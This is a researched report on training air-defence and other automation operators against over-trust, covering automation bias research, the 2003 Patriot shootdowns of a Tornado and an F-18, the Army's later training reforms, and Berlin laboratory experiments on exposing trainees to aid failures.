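# Training weapons operators not to over-trust automation: what has been tried and what the evidence shows

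## What over-trust in weapon systems is and what training is meant to change

Many modern weapons come with a decision aid, software that raises alerts, identifies objects or recommends an action while a person keeps the final decision. In air defence, for example, a radar follows each object in the sky as a "track", and a computer compares the track's speed, height, course and radio replies with stored profiles and labels it friendly, unknown or hostile. The radio replies include the response to IFF (identification friend or foe), an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer. The crew reads the label on a console and decides whether to fire.

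Over-trust means that the crew accepts the system's label for a target more readily than the system's real reliability justifies. This usually does no harm because the label is usually right. When it is wrong, the crew may attack its own side, as US Army Patriot missile crews did in 2003 when they shot down a British and an American aircraft. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count this among the harms of the problem. Governments now ask for training against over-trust, and armed forces have tried several kinds. It is less clear whether the training works, because most of the controlled experiments tested students, pilots or doctors, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe behavioural research on the problem in military settings as limited.

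### The errors and their names

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Mosier and colleagues, who studied pilots in highly automated cockpits, described it in 1998 as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. An air-defence operator with this bias might see the system label an object "hostile" and stop looking for other evidence.

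Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. A commission error is acting on an automated recommendation that is wrong. For example, the console marks a returning friendly jet as hostile and the operator recommends firing, although the jet's flight plan is one screen away. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the system gave no alert. For example, the software never flags a low, slow drone closing on the battery, and the operator does nothing although the raw radar return is in plain view. Many such errors stem from complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. After a quiet month, for instance, the operator no longer opens the page with a track's identification friend or foe (IFF) history.

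Trainers want operators to have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. An operator with calibrated trust accepts the system's labels on a clear day with few aircraft around and questions them once jamming starts. Training against over-trust can go too far and lead to algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct automated advice. For example, an operator who has had two false alarms in a night may dismiss a third alarm that is real. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress and shot the aircraft down.

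Automation bias can be large. In a simulator experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992, pilots had to deal with an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, although their own instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Shutting down an engine differs from firing a missile, but both can be urgent, drastic steps that a machine recommends with no sign of doubt, even when contrary evidence is within the operator's reach.

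Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias by how the operator handles evidence that contradicts the machine. In weak automation bias the operator never looks at the evidence, while in strong automation bias the operator sees the contradiction and follows the machine anyway. The difference matters for course design. A drill that makes crews open the flight plan ought to help an operator who never looks, but it may do little for one who reads the plan, notes that it fits the track, and concludes that the computer must have more information.

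They also argue that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available and the operator had a reasonable chance to use it. Their test case is Lavender, software the Israeli military used to draw up lists of potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved each target in a few seconds. If they had no time to check, the deaths resulted from wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. On either account, retraining the analysts would have done little to address the cause.

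### Why ordinary experience teaches over-trust

Operators base some of their trust in a system on its reputation before they use it. The rest comes from experience, and experience with a good system is misleading.

Suppose that an aid errs in 1% of uses and that a trainee works through 50 runs, judging one label in each. The chance that all 50 labels are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so most trainees who take a normal short course would never see the aid fail. The course would need about 300 labels to give a trainee a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the aid errs once in a thousand uses, only about one trainee in twenty would see an error in 50 runs.

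The calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but they probably do not. An identification system is more likely to make errors under jamming, in crowded airspace, or after somebody has loaded the wrong codes, and standard training scenarios tend to leave out these conditions. In that case, the true figure is lower than 39%.

A trainee who sees an aid give fifty right answers out of fifty has good evidence that it is generally reliable, but very poor evidence on whether it errs once in a hundred uses or once in a thousand. At a weapon console, that may be the difference that matters. The minority of trainees who do see an error also get a distorted picture. If the true error rate is 1%, a trainee who sees one error in 50 runs has seen a rate of 2%. Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who watch an algorithm err often go on to discount it even where it outperforms human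 judgment.

Experiments bear out the suspicion that a steady record breeds error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy went up and down. (Buying a better aid therefore does not remove the problem, although it does reduce the number of occasions on which the problem can do harm.)

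Experience gives little protection against over-trust. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments to that date and found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong advice from a diagnostic aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate in reading mammograms, although the inexperienced followed it more often. In Mosier's 1998 study of pilots, the more experienced ones committed more omission errors.

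### When a check is worth its price

Calling an operator complacent assumes that there is a right amount of checking. Under ordinary expected-loss reasoning, an operator should check when the chance that the aid is wrong, multiplied by the loss from acting on the error, exceeds the loss from checking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing a friendly aircraft and its crew counts as a loss of 1,000 units, and that one "hostile" label in a hundred is on a friendly aircraft. Firing on a "hostile" label without checking it then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units. The operator can check by radioing a neighbouring unit, which takes 15 seconds. If the track is still far away, the delay adds little expected loss, say 1 unit, so the operator should make the call.

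If the track looks like a missile less than a minute away, a fifteen-second delay might raise the chance that it gets through by five percentage points. If a hit would mean a loss of 400 units, the expected loss from making the call is about 0.05 × 400 = 20 units. That is more than the 10 units expected from firing unchecked, so the operator should accept the label. But if the IFF equipment has been dropping out all morning and the operator now puts the chance of a wrong label at 5%, the expected loss from firing unchecked rises to 50 units and the call is worth making. In practice, calibrated trust means adjusting to circumstances as in these three cases, where the right behaviour changes twice although the console and the label stay the same.

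The rule holds as stated only if the check would expose the error. If the radio call catches only half of all wrong labels, the expected saving is halved. In the last case the operator should still call, but only by a small margin (an expected saving of 25 against 20 for making the call).

An operator deciding whether to trust a "hostile" label needs to know how likely that label is to be wrong, which can differ greatly from the aid's overall error rate. Suppose an aid classifies 1,000 tracks, of which 990 are friendly and 10 hostile, and mislabels 1% of each. It will label about 10 friendly tracks and about 10 hostile ones as hostile, so about half of its hostile labels will be wrong even though it is 99% accurate overall. Where enemy aircraft are rare, an operator who skips the check because the aid is "99% accurate" has badly misread that figure.

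### Four ways to train, and what each should change

Failure exposure is meant to change trainees' beliefs by giving them a lower, more realistic estimate of the automation's reliability. Instructors make the automation fail during practice because, by the arithmetic above, most trainees would otherwise not experience an error. The danger is that their estimate ends up too low.

Verification drills aim to make checking a habit. The crew rehearses fixed steps for testing the system's output against independent information before acting, such as repeating the IFF query, comparing the track with the flight schedule, and calling the next unit. The drills are attractive under stress because they don't depend on what the crew thinks of the system. However, a drill that never varies can also lead crews to check when checking does more harm than good.

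A course can also give trainees knowledge of how the system errs, including which conditions produce wrong labels and what form the errors take. In the example above, the operator raised the estimated chance of error from 1% to 5% because the IFF was failing, which required knowing that IFF faults make errors more likely. In theory, this method therefore has the closest link to calibration.

Manual practice, in which operators periodically do the job without the aid, preserves their ability to classify a track themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues call deskilling a well-recognised long-term effect of automation bias. An operator who has lost the skill gains little from opening the raw radar picture, because they can no longer interpret much of it.

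The choice of training method depends partly on a dispute about why operators rely too much on automation. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues argued in 2000 that automation bias comes from limited mental processing, as people save effort by accepting the machine's answer. If that is right, drills look promising but lectures on reliability do not. Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency and bias to overtrust, which supports exposing operators to failures and teaching them about faults. But they give attention the central role in their model and find that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. An overloaded crew might therefore have accurate beliefs about its aid and still fail to check it.

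Training cannot remove some causes of over-trust, because they depend on decisions by designers and commanders. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias is stronger when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis, and when it does not indicate its confidence in each case. Workload, time limits and how responsibility is divided also matter.

### How to tell whether training worked

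Researchers mostly measure over-trust by counting behaviour, and the most direct measure is the share of relevant information an operator checks. The experimenter lists the items needed to verify the aid's label, such as the IFF reply, the altitude trend and the flight plan, and records how many the operator opened before acting. This measure is close to the definition of automation bias, which investigators typically identify by whether the operator checked anything. It also detects carelessness on the many trials where the aid is right and failing to check has no consequences.

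Another measure is how often trainees make errors when the aid fails. The experimenter plants wrong labels or missing alerts and counts how many trainees are misled, preferably alongside a comparison group. The 75% in the engine-fire experiment would mean much less without the comparison group's 25%. After the first planted failure, trainees know that the aid can fail and that somebody is testing for it, so their response to that first failure is the best guide to how a crew would behave on an ordinary watch.

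Both figures need to be read alongside a third, the share of correct advice that operators reject. A crew that always ignored its aid would never commit a commission error and would score very well on planted wrong labels, but it would also miss real attacks that the aid had detected. Kahn and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a survey experiment on target identification. Respondents gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then answer again. Switching from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice suggests bias, and keeping a wrong answer despite good advice suggests aversion. The human analyst served as a control, because people also follow bad advice from other people.

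Asking operators how far they trust the system is easier than any of these, but it is a weak substitute. Skitka and colleagues found that people who believed in the superior judgment of computers made more commission errors, but the relationship was weak. Such beliefs had strongly predicted compliance in their earlier study, where all the relevant data were easy to reach. They attributed the difference to effort, because vigilance matters much more than belief when information is harder to obtain. Weapon crews usually work under the harder condition, so a course might lower their stated trust considerably without changing how many checks they make. A single trust score also averages over situations, so it cannot show whether trust drops when jamming starts.

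### What governments ask for

The most explicit demand is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding 2023 statement that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under Provision G, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use well enough to understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgments that fit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision covers decision aids as well as weapons, but it does not specify a training method.

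The United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group's provisional text of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), changes the verbs to "prevent and mitigate" and keeps the qualifier "as much as possible". Under separate clauses, states should instruct commanders and operators in the weapons' capabilities and limitations, but the text does not link this training to automation bias or specify its content. The text also concerns weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so it mostly does not apply to a crew that makes its own decision on a computer's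 advice.

Delegates discussed the December text in Geneva in March 2026, as Varella (2026) reported for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In September, according to the transcript of a United Nations meeting, the group adopted its final report by consensus. The report set out elements for an instrument but left the instrument's legal nature open. The treaty's Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which many states and campaigners had wanted. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (As News, 2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

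The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already binds the American services. It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, whose software may identify and rank targets as long as an operator chooses which to engage. The military departments must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy "under realistic operational conditions", including what an adversary might do to it. The directive does not use the term automation bias or specify any training method.

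One clause of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons comes close to requiring evidence that training works. Before the department fields an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must verify that the services have demonstrated that training, together with design and doctrine, allows operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. But semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend manned installations against sudden or massed attack are exempt from this review, and most air-defence batteries would probably qualify for one of these exemptions. The wording may also change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, mentions a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy.

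Officials on three tracks have asked for training, but none has said what training works, and the research offers no agreed answer. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a study of Tesla's driver-assistance system, airliners, and Army and Navy air defence, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that leaders can mitigate it through training, design and processes. Both can be true if training reduces errors without eliminating them. How much it reduces them, in which people and for how long, is an empirical question that the Army had to face after the Patriot shootdowns.

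## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Army's retraining of its crews

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Crews can run it in semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. They used automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception.

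John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where misidentification is much more likely, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. After Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to rely on automatic operation and cut the training and experience of the crews. Hawley warned against this course in a 1992 paper, but by his own account the warning had no effect.

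### The Tornado and the F-18

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado appeared on the crew's screen with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

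A British board of inquiry traced the Patriot computer's mislabelling of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile to its rules for recognising such missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the board's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the rules covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

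The crew checked the label by sending an encrypted IFF query but got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's IFF equipment without warning the men on board. Patriot could also query in an older, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but this battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

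Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British board put it at about a minute. FlightGlobal, drawing on a US Central Command account, reported less than a minute and added that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley wrote in 2007 that it was under ten seconds, but only in passing, while the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The difference matters for training because a crew can make a radio call in a minute but not in ten seconds.

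Firing on the Tornado was a commission error. Whether it was automation bias is less clear if, as Jovchevski and colleagues argue, the operator must have had contrary evidence within reach, because the obvious check agreed with the computer. The crew could have waited, and the board found that the computer would probably have relabelled the track as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board also found that this crew's training had focused on generic threats and neglected specific Iraqi threats and how to recognise false alarms.

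After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode and could select a target but not fire. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at a battalion command post, who oversaw several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

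The interceptor was a PAC-3, which finds its target with its own seeker in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile for it to find, and it hit a US Navy F-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004) and died instantly. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this recommendation was based on hindsight. He believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an F-18.

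A drill for checking labels would probably have helped little in either case. Given enough time, it might have caught the false missile track, but the tactical director's own mistake was about the machine's settings. He either did not know or did not remember that "ready" meant "fire". He needed to know thoroughly how the automatic mode behaved and to recall this under pressure. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a reason to doubt a label that their one working check had just supported.

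### What the 18% figure measures

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against real ballistic missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft. The Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) therefore gives a rate of 18% for fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own or allied forces. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The figure excludes an incident in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one, because the battery was the target.

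The 18% is a share of launches, so it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine Iraqi missile engagements. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and Patriot had still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share of launches would have been about 0.2%.

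This explains much of the Defense Science Board's complaint about how the Army ran the system. Its task force thought that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. As with the 99% accurate aid in the previous section, operators had more reason to doubt a "hostile" label because real enemies were so rare.

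Eleven launches is also a very small sample, and the 95% confidence interval around two in eleven runs from about 2% to 52%. If the rate had stayed at two in eleven, a later campaign of a dozen launches would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of producing no fratricide, so a clean record over a few engagements is weak evidence that retraining worked.

### How the crews came to trust the system

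Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence, asked the laboratory in 2004 how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley recalls in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Vane was worried by a lack of vigilance, operators' failure to take in what their displays showed, and an "unwarranted trust in automation". Vane already had boards of inquiry to examine the shootdowns, and he wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where they were almost inevitable.

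Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They concluded that the problems began long before the war. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what that would involve or whether people could do it. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but this finding did not reach the crews' training or procedures. After 1991 the air-defence branch often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions, and it taught its people to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, which in the team's view is what the crews did in 2003.

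The best-known criticism of the training came from the Army's own board of inquiry, which found that Patriot training emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgment and concluded that the system was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley's team thought instructors had taught the air battle the same way as equipment setup, as a fixed sequence to master. Units then tested crews on the sequence, and crews who performed it well believed they were ready for combat.

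The investigators differed in how much weight they gave training. The British board listed firing doctrine and crew training together as one of eight contributory factors, alongside the aircraft's faulty IFF, the rules of engagement and the routing of aircraft. The Defense Science Board put IFF first, then the weak links between air-defence systems, and then the way the Army operated Patriot. It had seen the encrypted IFF mode perform badly in many exercises and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley's team, which specialised in human performance, made crew expertise one of its two main recommendations. The British and American investigators nevertheless agreed that the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

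Patriot crews had the usual reason to over-trust a system, that it was nearly always right, and they had also been told to trust it. Teaching them to check it would have had little effect while commanders kept rewarding speed and deference to the computer.

### What Hawley's team proposed

The laboratory's other main recommendation was to redesign the operators' role so that soldiers, not the software, decide whether to fire. The team then set out how to train people for that role in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), which defines "positive human control" as making firing decisions through conscious problem-solving rather than simply accepting the system's recommendation. A crew that fired solely because of the system's label for a target would not meet this definition, even if the label were right.

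They first asked how much practice the job takes. They used an estimate from research on expert performance that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. They compared this with the practice US crews actually got and with two similar jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify | Route |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot schooling, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
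| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months | Alternating courses and unit service, with regular hands-on examinations |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

An officer would get about 1,700 hours in eight months at the pace used for the 5,000-hour figure. The Israeli system also kept trainees away from live alerts until late in their training. Its operators automatically lost alert status if they failed a periodic examination. An air traffic controller who moved to another centre had to repeat the on-the-job phase.

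The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only training time. Hawley and his colleagues did not compare how often Israeli and American crews misidentified aircraft, and they did not claim that either benchmark was correct. The 5,000 hours come from studies of expertise in general, and the figures for US crews are the team's estimates from conversations with specialists. Longer training might also make operators more skilled but no less trusting of automation, since expertise does not protect against complacency. The team argued that the kind of practice matters more than its length, and they wanted deliberate practice, in which a trainee works on specific weaknesses under an expert who explains each mistake.

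The scenarios would also have to change. The Defense Science Board had asked for confusing exercises with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that if instructors simply add the false missile track of 2003 to the syllabus, crews will learn to recognise that one fault as another routine, and the next war will bring different faults. Scenarios should therefore vary, push crews out of their comfort zone and let them make mistakes. They also need replacing, because trainees recognise a scenario and start to game it after about three uses with the same group.

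The team wanted crews to learn both that the system can fail and when it does. Testers would have to push Patriot to the limits of its reliable performance and find out why it failed there, and the Army would have to be "brutally honest" with operators about the results. Crews could then develop calibrated trust. The proposal also addresses the weak point in the Tornado case, where the crew had no idea how easily a descending aircraft could match the system's rules for identifying an anti-radiation missile. The team acknowledged that even well-prepared crews might not develop such trust and that the question needed much more research.

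The Army certified trainees task by task, and Hawley and colleagues observed that a soldier could pass each task in order and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle. They also proposed standards for the whole job, measured by a crew's success in benchmark scenarios of known difficulty and applied the same way in schools and units. Trainees would leave the course when they reached the standard, however long that took. The US Navy had likewise rethought its training after the Vincennes shootdown and come to favour adaptive decision-making and team training.

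### What the Army adopted

In Hawley's 2017 account, the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the scenarios. They also encouraged trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track, and showed them how. The Army thus adopted some failure exposure and a form of verification drill, both described in the previous section.

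The Army also changed the crews' equipment. It added a control called Weapon Safe, which makes Patriot wait for an operator's explicit consent before engaging a track. This replaced the improvised practice of putting launchers on standby, which had failed in the F-18 case. The Army also wrote new software to correct faults found in the war, and it tried out a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level because it believed two people in a van could no longer run an engagement by themselves.

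The closest thing to a trial of the proposed training was a demonstration course that the laboratory built with the Air Defense School. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit practised on stand-alone trainers under expert military instructors, who used the deliberate-practice model. Hawley reported in 2011 that the course performed well and that soldiers responded well to it, but he gave no scores and mentioned no comparison group. The course may have been better than normal training, but his report doesn't show by how much, or whether its graduates caught more wrong labels.

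The Army adopted the equipment and let units acquire the stand-alone trainers, but it did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part of the reform. Hawley quotes a maxim from decades of military training research that how an instructor uses a simulator matters more than how much simulator there is.

Hawley gives two institutional reasons for this. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the programme manager must produce a plan to fix it before the Army releases the equipment to units. The independent evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a plan for faults in training, though it could report them to the commands that run the schools and units. The Army's personnel system also moves soldiers on before they become proficient, so a unit may lose its best operators soon after training them.

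### What later tests found

Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, the laboratory observed one unit preparing for an operational test of the new software and the fire coordination centre. The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not reach their performance objectives. Hawley wrote in 2007 that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

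J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, likewise found in a later test that Patriot's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard supplied, according to a comment Armed Forces Journal printed in 2011. His judgment is useful because much of the other evidence comes from Hawley, who designed the proposals, helped evaluate them and had an interest in their adoption. Staff at an advanced training facility also reported that crews often arrived from their home units needing extensive remedial lessons before they could use the facility.

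These results show that the problem persisted, but not how much effect the new training had, because too much else was changing. A crew in 2006 had different software, a different command post, and perhaps instructors who now told it to query the system. If fratricides had fallen, any of these changes could have been responsible. Similarly, Patriot units shot down no more friendly aircraft in the rest of the 2003 war, but the Air Force had taken away their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Hawley notes that there were no further Patriot launches.

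The same objection applies to blaming training for the failures. Hawley pointed out that when soldiers enter a test poorly prepared, nobody can tell the equipment's faults from its users' shortcomings. His team also found design and training harder to separate than expected, because each change to Patriot's controls altered the crews' tactics and required new training. To isolate the effect of training, the Army would have had to assign crews at random to the old or new course, give both groups the same software, and test them with the same false tracks. Hawley's reports describe no such comparison.

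By 2017 Hawley judged that the Army had only partly corrected the faults of 2003. It had not substantially lengthened training in schools or units, and most of its changes were additions to an old curriculum. Operators still did not stay in the job long enough to become truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when crews met situations they had not seen or trained for. His team had predicted this in 2006 for crews who learn particular failures by heart.

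Hawley had also become less confident that training could solve the problem. He wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon, since it may be unreasonable to ask anyone to stay alert for long periods and then intervene correctly. Patriot's automatic mode makes intervening harder because it gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement, so even a suspicious crew may be able to do little except stop the shot or let it go. Hawley's doubt is harder to dismiss because he had spent more than a decade pressing the Army to train its crews better.

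## Letting trainees see the aid fail: the Berlin life-support experiments

After 2003 the Army exposed Patriot trainees to false tracks, but it never compared them with trainees who had not seen any. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology made that kind of comparison with engineering students and a simulated spacecraft. In a series of experiments published from 2006 on, some trainees saw an automated aid fail during practice, while others were only told that it might. Dietrich Manzey, who worked on the whole series, also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. In his group's experiments, however, trainees who had seen the aid fail made far fewer errors when it failed again in the same way, though they gained little protection against other kinds of failure.

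### A simulated spacecraft and its fault-finding aid

The students worked with AutoCAMS, a program that simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, temperature and other cabin conditions within set limits, and they run automatically until something breaks. A valve may leak or jam, or a sensor may give false readings. The operator then has to work out what has failed, order the right repair from a menu, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the minute the repair takes. A wrong repair order leaves the fault in place.

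An automated aid raises an alarm when it detects a fault and displays a diagnosis with a list of steps for dealing with it. Air-defence software may similarly draw the crew's attention to a track and then label it hostile. An operator who waits for the alarm makes an omission error if the aid misses a fault, and an operator who orders the suggested repair makes a commission error if the diagnosis is wrong.

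The operator can check the aid at any time, because the program holds all the tank levels, gas flows and recent trends that a diagnosis depends on. But it shows a reading only when the operator clicks on it, and hides it again after ten seconds. The mouse log therefore recorded what each person opened and when. The researchers measured how closely people watched the cabin while the aid was silent by counting their clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault. They measured how well people checked a diagnosis by listing in advance the readings that would confirm or refute it, then calculating what share of these the operator opened before ordering the repair.

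The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at random, about once a minute. Complacency tends to appear when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention, as these did.

### Wrong diagnoses, then missed alarms

In the group's first training experiment, the researchers told all 24 participants that the aid could fail and also showed some of them wrong diagnoses during practice. In the later test, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Those five people are too few to show whether exposure prevented the errors themselves or only the careless checking that often came before them.

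*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, also reports a result from an exploratory analysis. While the aid reported no fault, the people who had seen it misdiagnose watched the cabin no more closely than the others did. They seemed to have lost faith in its diagnoses but not in its alarm. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that distrust of one function of a system spreads to others, so the result needed a proper test.

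Bahner and colleagues provided one in 2008 by reversing the design. They recruited 24 engineering students who had never used the program, and analysed 23 after excluding one who ignored the instructions. In a four-hour session the students learned to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid handled all ten faults correctly. For the other half, it gave no alarm for two faults and diagnosed the other eight correctly. To make sure these students noticed both misses, the experimenter had them record every fault and told them every 20 minutes how well they had done.

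The 100-minute test came straight afterwards and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Measure in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per minute while the aid was silent (faults 1 to 9) | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
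| Failed to notice the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Share of needed readings opened before accepting a diagnosis (faults 1 to 9) | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The exposed students opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The groups differed much more at the first fault the aid missed. Four out of five students in the warned-only group let a reading drift beyond its outer limit without noticing, although the researchers had told them earlier in the same session that this could happen. The extra monitoring may not explain this gap, because students who caught the fault had not monitored the cabin significantly more than those who did not. The exposed students had also received meaningful feedback on their detection of unannounced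 faults, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that feedback from that of seeing the aid fail.

The difference between the groups had disappeared by the second fault the aid missed. After experiencing one failure during the test, the students who had only been warned cut their error rate from 80% to 22%. That failure taught them about as much as two staged failures had taught the others. The timing of this lesson hardly matters in a laboratory, but a missile crew that learned it in action might lose whatever it was defending, so the case for failure exposure is that operators experience their first failure in training.

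### How much 21 students can establish

The percentages at the first missed fault correspond to 8 of 10 students in the warned-only group and 2 of 11 in the exposed group. Bahner and colleagues do not account for the other two of the 23 students. They tested the difference between the groups with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples.

If exposure made no difference, the ten of the 21 students who failed to notice the fault would be a random selection from the whole group. There are 352,716 ways to choose 10 people from 21. Exactly eight of the ten come from the warned-only group in 2,475 of these (45 ways to choose 8 of its 10 members, times 55 ways to choose 2 of the 11 exposed students), nine in 110, and all ten in 1. The probability that eight or more would come from the warned-only group is therefore 2,586 / 352,716, or about 0.007.

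Chance is a poor explanation for this gap. If exposure had no effect, a gap this large in the predicted direction would occur about seven times in a thousand, or about nine times in a thousand if we also count equally unlikely gaps in the opposite direction.

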